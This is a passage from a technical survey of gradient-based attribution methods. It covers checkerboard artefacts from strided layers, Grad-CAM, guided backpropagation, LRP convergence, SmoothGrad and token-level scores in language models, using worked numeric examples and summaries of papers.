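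The same paper gives indirect evidence that the grid affects what these networks compute. The researchers adjusted an image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same internal activations in ResNet50 as a real animal photograph. They then fed both images to other networks and compared the activations. In the table, a higher cosine similarity means a closer match to the real photograph. The second row shows an alternative method that used an image generator.

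| Reconstruction from the second stage of ResNet50 | Tested on ResNet34 | Tested on VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.931 | 0.670 |
| Image generator | 0.878 | 0.716 |

Gradient descent did better on ResNet34, which has strided convolutions like ResNet50, and worse on VGG19, which shrinks images by max pooling. This would happen if the errors in the reconstructed image were mostly at positions that have little effect on either ResNet. But the two ResNets have more in common than their strides, so the comparison can't prove this explanation.

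### Pooling

Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising each small block, often 2×2 pixels, in one number. Average pooling passes a quarter of the incoming gradient back to each of the four pixels. Max pooling keeps only the largest value, so it passes the whole gradient to the pixel with that value and nothing to the other three. The resulting gradient pattern is less regular than a strided convolution's because the largest value can be anywhere in the block.

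Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much fine detail the gradient contains at each layer of a ResNet50. The amount jumped at every max-pooling layer in both a trained and an untrained network, so training isn't needed to produce this noise. Average pooling reduced it. Their method of filtering out the noise made less difference for a vision transformer than for convolutional networks, which suggests that the noise in transformers has other causes.

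### Why untrained convolutions draw edges

Gradient maps of untrained convolutional networks can show the outlines of objects, even without an input multiplier. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a single-layer network that applies one 3×3 filter with a stride of 1, sets negative results to zero (the ReLU) and sums the rest. Each pixel contributes to nine filter outputs, and its gradient is the sum of the weights connecting it to the active outputs, meaning those above zero. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of its nine outputs are active.

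In a flat area all nine outputs are equal, so they are either all active or all inactive, and every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge only some are active, so the gradient changes.

One dimension is enough to see this. Suppose the filter computes 2 × (pixel) − 1 × (next pixel), and a row of pixels steps from dark to bright:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
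| Filter output | 1 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Active | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both flat areas and differs only at the step, even though the weights are untrained. This filter misses the opposite step, from 4 down to 1, because all its outputs stay active there. It also misses a faint step from 1 to 1.5. A network with many random filters detects more kinds of edges. If random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, about half of the filters have weights with a negative sum. Such a filter is inactive in every flat area of positive brightness, so its gradient map is blank except near edges.

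The effect depends on the convolution applying the same few weights everywhere. A random linear model has an unrelated weight for each pixel, so its gradient is white noise. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle may apply to networks with many layers. If so, it could explain some of the similarity between trained and random networks that remained when Kokhlikyan and colleagues removed the input multiplier from IG.

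The slopes at the edges are correct for the random network. But if outlines appear without training, an outline in a trained network's map is weak evidence that the network has learned to use that shape.

### Replacing the strided layers

If the checkerboard comes from strided layers, replacing them should remove it. Herdt and colleagues tested this on three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced every strided convolution except the first with two ordinary 3×3 convolutions separated by bilinear downsampling, which shrinks its input by averaging neighbouring values. They trained each replacement to reproduce the original layer's output and left the rest of the network unchanged.

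They also tested a simpler remedy that requires no training. Whenever the gradient passes back through a strided layer, this method averages four copies of it, shifted by zero or one position in each direction, and leaves the network's predictions unchanged. In the 2×2 example, every pixel would then get (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A third version applies the same averaging to the layer's input, which changes the predictions too.

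| | Bilinear replacement | Averaged gradient | Averaged input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 accuracy (originally 73.29%) | 73.12% | unchanged | 53.25% |
| ResNet50 accuracy (originally 76.15%) | 76.05% | unchanged | 73.00% |
| Total variation of gradient maps | −12.6% | −19.5% | −21.8% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | +2.14% | +0.84% | −7.02% |

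Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring scores, so a lower value means a smoother map. The deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are greyed out, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For the insertion score, the test starts from a blurred photograph and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. The table's deletion and insertion results are for DeepLift, which, like IG, compares the input with a baseline.

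Herdt and colleagues computed most of their maps for hidden layers, where the checkerboard was strong, and then enlarged them to the size of the photograph. In their ResNet34 examples, DeepLift maps of the input pixels were smooth even before any change to the network. The results are therefore stronger evidence about maps of intermediate layers than about ordinary pixel maps.

The bilinear replacement kept the accuracy almost unchanged and made the maps smoother, but the deletion score got 11.8% worse on average. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may rely on fewer pixels because of its strides, while the replacement relies on pixels more evenly. Deleting those few pixels would then harm the original more than the replacement.

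The averaged gradient gives a cleaner comparison because it explains the same network as before. Its deletion score was also 16.2% worse, so the smoothing seems to have removed some information about which pixels matter to this network.

When the deletion test follows a checkerboard, it makes many scattered holes in the photograph. Another possible explanation is that these confuse a network more than one compact hole of the same total area would. Repeating the test with the checkerboard shifted by one cell could separate the two explanations, because the holes would be just as scattered but would miss the favoured positions.

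The 11.8% worsening in deletion is only about 0.005 in absolute terms, because the best deletion scores for the two ordinary ResNets were about 0.045. Their best insertion scores were about 0.7, so the 2.14% gain is about 0.015. The bilinear replacement might therefore score slightly better on a measure that subtracts deletion from insertion. Muzellec and colleagues used such a measure, and their filtering raised the score of plain gradients on ResNet50 from 0.18 to 0.28. So the two papers needn't contradict each other, although one recommends smoothing and the other found that it worsened deletion scores.

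### Is the checkerboard an artefact?

By the definition used so far, the checkerboard is not an artefact. In the 2×2 example, brightening a bottom-right pixel lowers the output, and no re-encoding that preserves the model's behaviour changes that. The ResNet34 result for averaged inputs also supports this. Blending neighbouring positions lowered the trained network's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so its predictions depended on detail at that scale.

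However, the network doesn't need this dependence to classify images accurately. The bilinear version of ResNet34 has different slopes but almost the same accuracy, and its probability for the correct class differed from the original's by 0.024 on average. As with gradients in off-data directions, similar predictions on real photographs don't determine the slopes for single pixels. Odena and colleagues say the favoured pixels are favoured "for no good reason" and suggest that they might make a network easier to attack, though they did not test this.

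A network can also do well if it has the smoothing from the start. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, trained networks with a fixed averaging layer before each strided convolution. This removed the checkerboard from the gradients and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy for all four networks they tried, including ResNet-18, which went from 81.2% to 86.2%. They attribute the gain to cleaner gradients during training, but it could also come from the layer changing what the network computes.

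The pattern is worth keeping when searching for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Someone asking which part of a dog the network responds to can average the pattern out, because the favoured pixels would stay in the same places if the dog moved slightly to the left. The averaged map shows how the network responds to small neighbourhoods rather than single pixels.

### Patches in vision transformers

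A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. Later layers exchange information between tokens through attention, which computes how much each token draws on every other. The patch step is a strided convolution. In ViT-B/16, a standard model, the kernel width and stride are both 16 pixels, so each pixel belongs to exactly one patch.

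*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares ViT-B/16 with two ResNets and reports a visible patch structure in the ViT's gradient-based maps. According to the paper, the gradient reaches each patch separately, which limits the map's resolution to the patch size and often makes scores look uniform within a patch.

The patch step allows sudden jumps in the scores at patch borders, because neighbouring pixels on either side of a border get their gradients through different tokens. It doesn't force the scores inside a patch to be uniform. A patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a token in this model also has 768 numbers, so the patch step can produce almost any pattern inside a patch. If the scores there look uniform, the learned weights or the display must be responsible.

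Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace grid patterns in transformer maps to both the patch step and attention. They accept that these patterns are part of the model's behaviour, but object that the patterns are much the same for every image and so reveal little about a particular prediction.

Because the grid is fixed to the frame, DAVE can blur it by rotating the photograph. It rotates the photograph by up to 20 degrees, computes a map and rotates the map back, then averages 50 such maps. The evidence in the picture lines up across the maps and remains after averaging, while the grid blurs because it ends up at a different angle each time. DAVE also adds a little noise to the image and leaves out the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the attention weights.

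In a localisation test on ViT-B/16, DAVE scored 60.2%, compared with 32.7% for Gradient × Input and 39.9% for IG. The score measures whether the map's highest point falls on the object. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from removing the grid and how much from DAVE's other changes. A map with a higher score also isn't necessarily more faithful, since the network may use the background.

### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

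Grad-CAM avoids the pixel grid by scoring positions in a late layer. By that point the network has turned the image into a set of feature maps, each a small grid showing how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. Let A^k_ij be the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and let Z be the number of positions. Grad-CAM first computes one weight for each feature map, the average gradient over all positions:

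α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

map_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij)

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −1. At a position where their values are 4 and 0, the score is their weighted sum, 2. Where the values are 0 and 2, the weighted sum is −2, and the score is 0 because negative sums are set to zero.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, which cancels any checkerboard pattern but also discards all the gradient's information about location. The location information in a Grad-CAM map comes entirely from the feature maps, which multiply the averaged gradient much as the input multiplies the gradient in Gradient × Input.

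Grad-CAM's final step enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph, which creates another grid pattern. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) studied this pattern in three transformers, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. All three end in a 7×7 feature map, so Grad-CAM computes 49 scores and stretches them by a factor of 32 in each direction to cover 224×224 pixels. The maps show square blocks whose edges line up with the 49 cells.

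The blocks are an artefact in the strict sense, because they come from enlarging the map and would change with another way of enlarging it. Swin computes attention within square windows that shift from layer to layer, but shifted windows aren't needed to produce the blocks. PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S don't have them, and their blocks are at least as strong.

Swin's per-pixel gradient maps show a finer texture that lines up with the attention windows. Nishankar and colleagues think the windows may channel the gradient, but they present this as a qualitative observation and did not measure it. One could test it by shifting the photograph a few pixels and checking whether the texture moves with the photograph or stays with the windows.

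For transformers, "Grad-CAM" can refer to several different calculations. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published uses, found that papers often don't state which layer, tokens or averaging procedure they used. The choice of layer matters in ViT-B/16, for example, because the model computes its prediction from a single class token, so the image tokens in its final output get no gradient. Nishankar and colleagues therefore had to use an earlier point in the last block. They also measured how much Grad-CAM maps change under tiny changes to the image. For the same model, the average was 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another.

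### Do rankings carry over between architectures?

Most comparisons of explanation methods use convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues tested whether the results hold for other kinds of network by running 13 methods on eight networks with the same 1,000 photographs. One network was the convolutional ResNet-50, and the others were transformers of various designs, some of which also use convolutions. Some methods don't work on every network, so the ranking comparison covers only those that do.

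For each network, the methods were ranked by how often a map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation.

Near-ties between methods probably lower these correlations. The boxes are large and central, so even a random point falls inside one 61% of the time, and eight of the eleven methods that ran on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92. Small differences between their scores can change the ranking. Nishankar and colleagues therefore prefer a second measure, the share of the map's total score that lies within the object's exact outline.

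| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest point in the box** | | | | | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| **Share within the outline** | | | | | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
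| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

VarGrad is the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM gets a perfect score on Swin-B but scores 0.51 on the stricter measure, so about half of its map lies outside the object.

Nishankar and colleagues applied the stricter measure to four gradient methods and two versions of Grad-CAM. VarGrad scored highest, or tied for highest, among the gradient methods on all eight networks. The large changes in rank between networks come mostly from the two versions of Grad-CAM, which rank first or close to first on some networks and last on EfficientViT-B2. A ranking of gradient methods alone may therefore transfer between networks better than the overall correlation suggests.

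Grad-CAM assumes that each position in the last feature map still describes the same position in the image. Nishankar and colleagues argue that linear attention breaks this link by mixing information from the whole image into every position. In a check on 20 images, the strength of the final features varied about half as much across positions in EfficientViT as in Swin, which is consistent with their argument. The explanation seems incomplete, because ViT-B/16 also mixes information globally and Grad-CAM did well on it.

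Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights positions using second and third derivatives, divides by a sum that can come close to zero, which makes the weights explode. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens when attention connects all tokens at once. Tiny changes to the image altered Grad-CAM++ maps by 17.2 on average on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16, the highest point of the map fell in the box only 49% of the time. In a rerun, the method failed to produce a usable map for 78 of 100 images on MaxViT-S.

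The eight networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so we can't attribute every difference in the benchmark to architecture. Its rankings are based on how well maps locate the object, not how accurately they describe the model. If a network recognised boats partly by the surrounding water, a correct map would highlight the water and lose points for it. The benchmark also measured faithfulness, as the correlation between a map's scores and the change in output when pixels are altered, but the averages all lay between −0.072 and 0.085 and did not separate the methods.

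## Methods that alter or smooth the gradient

Gradient maps of deep networks often look like scattered specks. Two popular methods produce cleaner maps, but neither shows the model's gradient at the input itself. Guided backpropagation discards part of the signal as it passes back through the network, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input.

### Guided backpropagation in a network of three neurons

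During backpropagation, each neuron receives a signal from the layers above it, the derivative of the output with respect to that neuron's value. A ReLU passes the signal on if the neuron was active and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal if it is negative. DeconvNet, an older method, blocks only negative signals, regardless of whether the neuron was active.

Suppose a network has two inputs, three ReLU neurons with values h₁, h₂ and h₃, and no biases. Its output is 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 4h₃. For the input (2, 1), the neurons' values are 3, 1 and 0, so the output is 6 − 3 + 0 = 3.

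| Neuron | Weights | Value | Signal | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | passes | passes | passes |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | −3 | passes | blocks | blocks |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | blocks | passes | blocks |
| **Map** | | | | (−1, 5) | (−2, 6) | (2, 2) |

Each map is the sum, over the neurons that pass a signal back, of the neuron's weights times its signal. The gradient is 2·(1, 1) − 3·(1, −1) = (−1, 5), so raising the first input by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. Guided backpropagation gives that input a score of +2 because it drops neuron 2, whose signal is negative. In a deeper network, it drops negative signals at every ReLU, and a signal that one layer blocks never reaches the layers below.

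The guided map also depends less on which output we explain. If a second output is h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 2h₃, its gradient is (0.5, 1.5), which points in a different direction from the first output's gradient, (−1, 5). But its guided map is (1, 1), which looks identical to the first output's map, (2, 2), once we scale both for display.

### Why the guided map resembles the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. Their proof is for a network with one convolutional layer, one dense layer and random Gaussian weights.

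Consider a single image patch y. A filter with weights w is active if w·y is positive, so all the active filters point to the same side as y. The map at this patch is the sum of the active filters' weights, each multiplied by the signal that reaches the filter. With the plain gradient, half the signals are negative and the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals. The parts of the weights that point along y then add up, while the sideways parts tend to cancel. If the weights have standard deviation c, the average contribution per filter is

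(c²/2π) · y/|y|

so the patch reappears in the map, whichever class we explain. Because of the division by |y|, a dim patch comes back as strongly as a bright one. Nie and colleagues assume patches of equal length when they conclude that the map approximates the image itself.

We can use the same assumptions to estimate how clear the copy is. With N filters that each cover p numbers, the ratio of copy to noise within one patch is about √(N/p)/π. Nie and colleagues' convolutional network had 256 filters that each covered 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers, which gives a ratio of 0.42. Each pixel lies in about 12 overlapping patches, which raises the ratio to roughly 1.5. Their fully connected network had 4,096 neurons that each covered all 150,528 numbers in the image, which gives a ratio of 0.05. These estimates fit their results, since the convolutional network's map showed a recognisable cat and the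 fully connected network's map showed noise.

DeconvNet produces noise in this simple network too, because it also lets through the weights of inactive filters. With max pooling, it behaves much like guided backpropagation. The largest value in a pooling window usually belongs to an active filter, so the pooling layer blocks most of the inactive ones.

For trained networks, Nie and colleagues give an approximate argument, not a proof. The convolutional layers of VGG-16 let some patches through, such as those with edges, and filter out others. The neurons of the first dense layer have similarly distributed weights, so they all send back nearly the same picture, and the choice of class has little effect on the map. When a tiny perturbation made the network classify a panda as a "busby", the gradient map changed considerably, but the guided map stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 photographs,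 switching to another class also changed gradient maps far more than guided ones.

Nie and colleagues conclude that guided maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This is slightly too strong for trained networks, because the convolutional layers determine which image patches remain in the map. A guided map can show what the early layers respond to, but it is poor evidence about why the network predicted one class over another.

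### When every matrix is non-negative

Other methods become insensitive to the class being explained for a different reason. In the z⁺-rule, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one.

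For example, suppose every layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and the second neuron splits its relevance 40% to 60%. We start with all the relevance on "dog" or all of it on "cat":

| Layers passed | Starting from "dog" | Starting from "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
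| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer mixes the two columns with positive weights, which shrinks the difference between them, here to 30% of its previous size. In the limit, the product has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives a multiple of c, namely c·(γᵀv). The choice of class then affects only the map's overall scale, which plotting software removes.

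Negative entries can prevent this. If each layer instead multiplied by the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), the two signals would stay at right angles through any number of layers.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes. They sent pairs of random relevance vectors backwards through VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for 200 photographs and compared the vectors as they approached the input. Most of the altered methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. With the z⁺-rule, even a six-layer network had a median similarity above 0.999999. For the methods that converge, maps for the correct class and a random class had a structural similarity close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for methods that don't.

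Convolutions slow the convergence, because a 1×1 convolution mixes the features at each position without mixing positions. Some practitioners therefore use a signed rule in the dense layers and a mostly positive one in the convolutional layers. With this combination on VGG-16, changing the class can still change the brightness of each region of the map, but not the details inside it.

### Which methods the arguments cover

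The two arguments reach similar conclusions but overlap less than this suggests. The rank-one theorem assumes that the backward pass is a plain matrix product. Guided backpropagation sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU, so its backward pass isn't linear and the theorem does not apply.

| Method | Image recovery (Nie and colleagues) | Rank one (Sixt and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Proved for random weights, approximated for trained ones | Outside the theorem, but converged in tests |
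| DeconvNet | Approximate, and only with max pooling | Outside the theorem, but converged in tests |
| LRP with the z⁺-rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation BP | Not covered | Covered by the theorem |
| PatternAttribution | Not covered | No proof, but converged in tests |
| Plain gradient | Noise for random weights | Does not converge |
| SmoothGrad, IG | Not covered | Do not converge, as they average true gradients |
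| DeepLift | Not covered | Did not converge in tests |

DeepLift avoids this convergence because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two, DeepLift converged as well. They also say that a map that ignores the later layers might be adequate for some tasks, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where the signs may be local details with little conflicting evidence.

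Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, look for one explanation of both groups. They observe that guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule both drop negative terms, which raises the inner product of the map with the input. In the three-neuron network, dropping neuron 2 removes its contribution of −3, which raises the inner product from 3 for the gradient to 6 for the guided map. The cosine similarity with the input rises from 0.26 to 0.95.

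A larger inner product with the input does not always mean a closer match in direction. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and two active neurons have weights (1, 5) and (0.1, 5), with signals 1 and −1. The gradient is (0.9, 0), which points exactly along the input. The guided map is (1, 5), which has a slightly larger inner product with the input but a cosine similarity of only 0.2. Zheng and colleagues proved that the map approaches the input, but only for random networks with one large hidden layer, where such cases average out.

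By the paper's own theorem, a random network also gives back the input. The maps' resemblance to the input is therefore weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that they show the input information the model uses. The same is true of outlines, which untrained convolutions also produce.

### SmoothGrad as a frequency filter

SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone. If ε is the noise, usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the averaged map is

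SG(x) = E[g(x + ε)]

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses this as a filter. Frequency here means how rapidly the model's output rises and falls as one pixel gets brighter, not how fine the detail in a photograph is. Taking the derivative amplifies high frequencies, and averaging over noise damps them.

A single wave, f(x) = sin(kx), shows both effects. Its slope is k·cos(kx), so faster waves have steeper slopes. With noise, we have to average

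cos(k(x + ε)) = cos(kx)cos(kε) − sin(kx)sin(kε)

The second term averages to zero because positive and negative ε are equally likely. For Gaussian noise, the average of cos(kε) is exp(−k²σ²/2). The result is

SG(x) = k · exp(−k²σ²/2) · cos(kx)

The factor in front of cos(kx) is the gain. It is largest at k = 1/σ, so the noise level determines which frequencies dominate the map.

| Frequency k | Gain without noise | Gain with σ = 0.1 | Gain with σ = 0.5 |
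|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.07 | 0.00004 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.33 | practically 0 |

Suppose a model computes sin(2x₁) + sin(10x₂), and the input is (0, 0). With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad gives x₁ a score of 1.96 and x₂ a score of 6.07. With σ = 0.5, the scores are 1.21 and almost 0. The ranking reverses although the model and the input are the same.

These gains apply to an average over infinitely many noisy copies. For k = 30 and σ = 0.1, individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 21, so an average of 256 copies has a random error of about 1.3, four times the true value of 0.33. Some of the specks in a SmoothGrad map may therefore come from too few samples.

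### How the settings change the map

Mehrpanah and colleagues show that ResNet-50's SmoothGrad maps for some photographs change visibly with the noise level, and that some pixels change sign. They also find sign changes in IG (without its multiplier) when they stop the path partway between the input and the baseline. Stopping partway amounts to choosing a different baseline, so some changes are to be expected.

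They recommend squaring each gradient before averaging, and they propose two ways to avoid an arbitrary noise level. One chooses a level for each image by a formula, and the other, SpectralLens, averages over many levels. They tested the methods on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with the transformer ViT-B/16, by inserting or deleting the highest-ranked pixels first:

| | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
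|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, signed | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.375 | 0.209 |
| Squared, with noise chosen per image | 0.412 | 0.170 |

SpectralLens had the best deletion score, 0.149.

The benefit of squaring may have little to do with frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked pixels in the signed maps by the negative of their scores, which put a pixel with a large positive slope last, while squaring moves it to the front. Ranking the signed averages by absolute value would be a fairer comparison.

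Their theory also has a gap here. They derive a formula in which noise damps the high frequencies of squared gradients as well, but for a single wave the average squared slope is

(k²/2) · (1 + exp(−2k²σ²) · cos(2kx))

At x = 0 and k = 10, this is 100 without noise, 57 with σ = 0.1 and 50 with σ = 0.5. More noise makes the score depend less on where the input lies on the wave, but it does not reduce the contribution of the rapid oscillation. The formula fails because its derivation treats a multiplication as a convolution. The rule for choosing the noise per image relies on the same formula, so it is better treated as a heuristic that did well in this test than as a derived optimum.

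### Smoothness and faithfulness

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures how far smoothing moves an explanation from the model's own gradient. It treats a smoothed map as the gradient of a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for the model. The "explanation gap" is the squared difference between the model's gradient and the surrogate's. Most methods never construct their surrogate explicitly, so the paper substitutes the difference between the average spatial frequency of each map and that of the plain gradient. Grainy maps have a high average frequency.

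The table gives these averages, in the paper's units, for two small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette and for ResNet-50. One small network uses ReLUs, and the other uses softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

| Average frequency of the map | Small ReLU network | Small softplus network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 | 0.247 |
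| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.202 | 0.294 |
| IG | 0.396 | 0.205 | 0.253 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad makes the map much smoother but introduces a gap of 0.104. The softplus network's plain gradient gives an even smoother map with no gap, so one way to get a clean and exact map is to train a smoother model.

To compare the networks fairly, the researchers stopped training at 60% validation accuracy, well below the 87–89% that ResNet18 reached on Imagenette in Woerl and colleagues' experiments. Without this limit, the smoother networks ended up less accurate than the ReLU network.

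The guided maps show how much the substitute can miss. Their gap on the softplus network is zero, probably because guided backpropagation alters only ReLUs and this network has none. On ResNet-50 they are grainier than the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues noticed a grid-like texture in guided maps of the same architecture. This texture may contribute to the graininess, and it possibly comes from strided convolutions.

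Two maps can have the same average frequency but highlight different places. For example, the gap between a gradient map and the same map turned upside down is zero. This is a weakness because an explanation of an image has to put its scores in the right place, though Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues list insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage. A small gap is therefore only weak evidence that a method has left the map unchanged, although a large gap does show that the method has changed it.

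The definition also makes the plain gradient the most faithful map, because its gap is zero by construction. We therefore can't use the measure to test whether the plain gradient answers the user's question.

### When the neighbourhood is what matters

SmoothGrad has a good defence on this point. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average, so SmoothGrad is the exact slope of

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

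which is the model's average output over a neighbourhood of the input. For Gaussian noise, it also equals the slope of the straight-line fit (by least squares) to the model's outputs in that neighbourhood. So a SmoothGrad map can be correct about the neighbourhood and wrong about the point.

The model f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(30x) adds a small, fast ripple to a steady trend. At x = 0, its plain gradient is 4, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives about 1.03.

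| Increase in x | Actual change in output | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.565 | 2.0 | 0.52 |

The gradient is right for the small step and SmoothGrad for the large one.

Averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood of the input is better than using the plain gradient if the input comes from a sensor with a known error, since an explanation that depends on differences smaller than the error would change from one reading to the next. It also suits someone who wants to know the effect of a sizeable change. SmoothGrad is also a good choice for a system that averages its predictions over noisy copies of the input before deciding, because it gives the exact gradient of that averaged score. The plain gradient is better for finding tiny changes that could fool a classifier, because smoothing can hide the steep slopes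 that make those changes effective.

The noise also has to produce variations that the user cares about. Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, which moves a photograph off the data manifold. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour acknowledge that this noise ignores the structure of the data. They also found that ResNet-50's predictions became less certain as they added noise to ImageNet photographs, then more certain again beyond some level. They set their maximum noise just below that level because maps above it looked worse. A doctor who wants to know how a diagnosis would change for slightly different patients needs variations that resemble real scans, and SmoothGrad with independent pixel noise does not provide them.

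## Token embeddings, normalisation and position in language models

A token can't change by a small amount, so we differentiate a language model's output with respect to the token's embedding instead. The gradient has one value for each of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in the embedding, and a readable map needs one score per token. The scores depend on how we combine these values and on the model's normalisation layers, which can make the values cancel.

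### One score per token

Let x be a token's embedding and g the gradient with respect to x. The table shows three rules applied to an embedding of (3, 1) with a gradient of (1, −3).

| Rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | x₁g₁ + x₂g₂ | 0 |
| Gradient norm | √(g₁² + g₂²) | 3.16 |
| Norm of the products | √((x₁g₁)² + (x₂g₂)²) | 4.24 |

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses the signed sum of Gradient × Input over the embedding's dimensions. This sum estimates the token's contribution relative to a vector of zeros, and we can add the scores of several tokens.

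In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) use the gradient norm and show that it is the largest change in output, per unit of distance, that a tiny shift of the embedding can cause. The norm discards the sign, as the absolute values in a saliency map do. The most effective shift rarely reaches another word's embedding, because the vocabulary is a finite set of points in the embedding space. Training doesn't directly constrain the slopes between those points.

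Another problem is that the norm of the products depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Suppose we rotate all the embeddings and add a first step to the model that undoes the rotation, so that the model behaves as before. In the example, x and g are perpendicular, so we can choose a rotation that turns them into (3.16, 0) and (0, −3.16). The signed sum is still 0 and the gradient norm is still 3.16, but the norm of the products falls from 4.24 to 0. Liu and colleagues use the norm of the products for the versions of Gradient × Input and IG that they compare with their own method.

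BERT embeds each token as the sum of a word vector, a position vector and a text-segment vector. The gradient is the same for all three, so its norm scores the word and its position together. The signed sum of gradient times input can separate them, because it splits into one term for each vector. Many newer models have no position vector and instead encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares.

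### When one word is several tokens

Tokenisers split rare words into pieces. One might divide "unfathomable" into "un", "fathom" and "able", while another keeps "fathomable" whole. If each token's score is a signed sum, the word's score is the total over its pieces, but if it is a gradient norm, we have to choose how to combine the pieces. If each of the three pieces has a norm of 1, their mean is 1, the square root of their summed squares is 1.73, and their sum is 3. An undivided word with a norm of 1.5 therefore ranks above "unfathomable" under the mean and below it under the other two rules. The square root of the summed squares keeps the meaning of a single token's norm, because it gives the largest effect of a tiny shift spread over all the pieces.

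Splitting a word into tokens also changes what a score measures. If we mask only "fathom" in "unfathomable", the model still receives "un" and "able", which may partly reveal the missing piece. The score of one piece therefore measures what it adds to the others. To compare models with different tokenisers, we should score the same words or passages in each.

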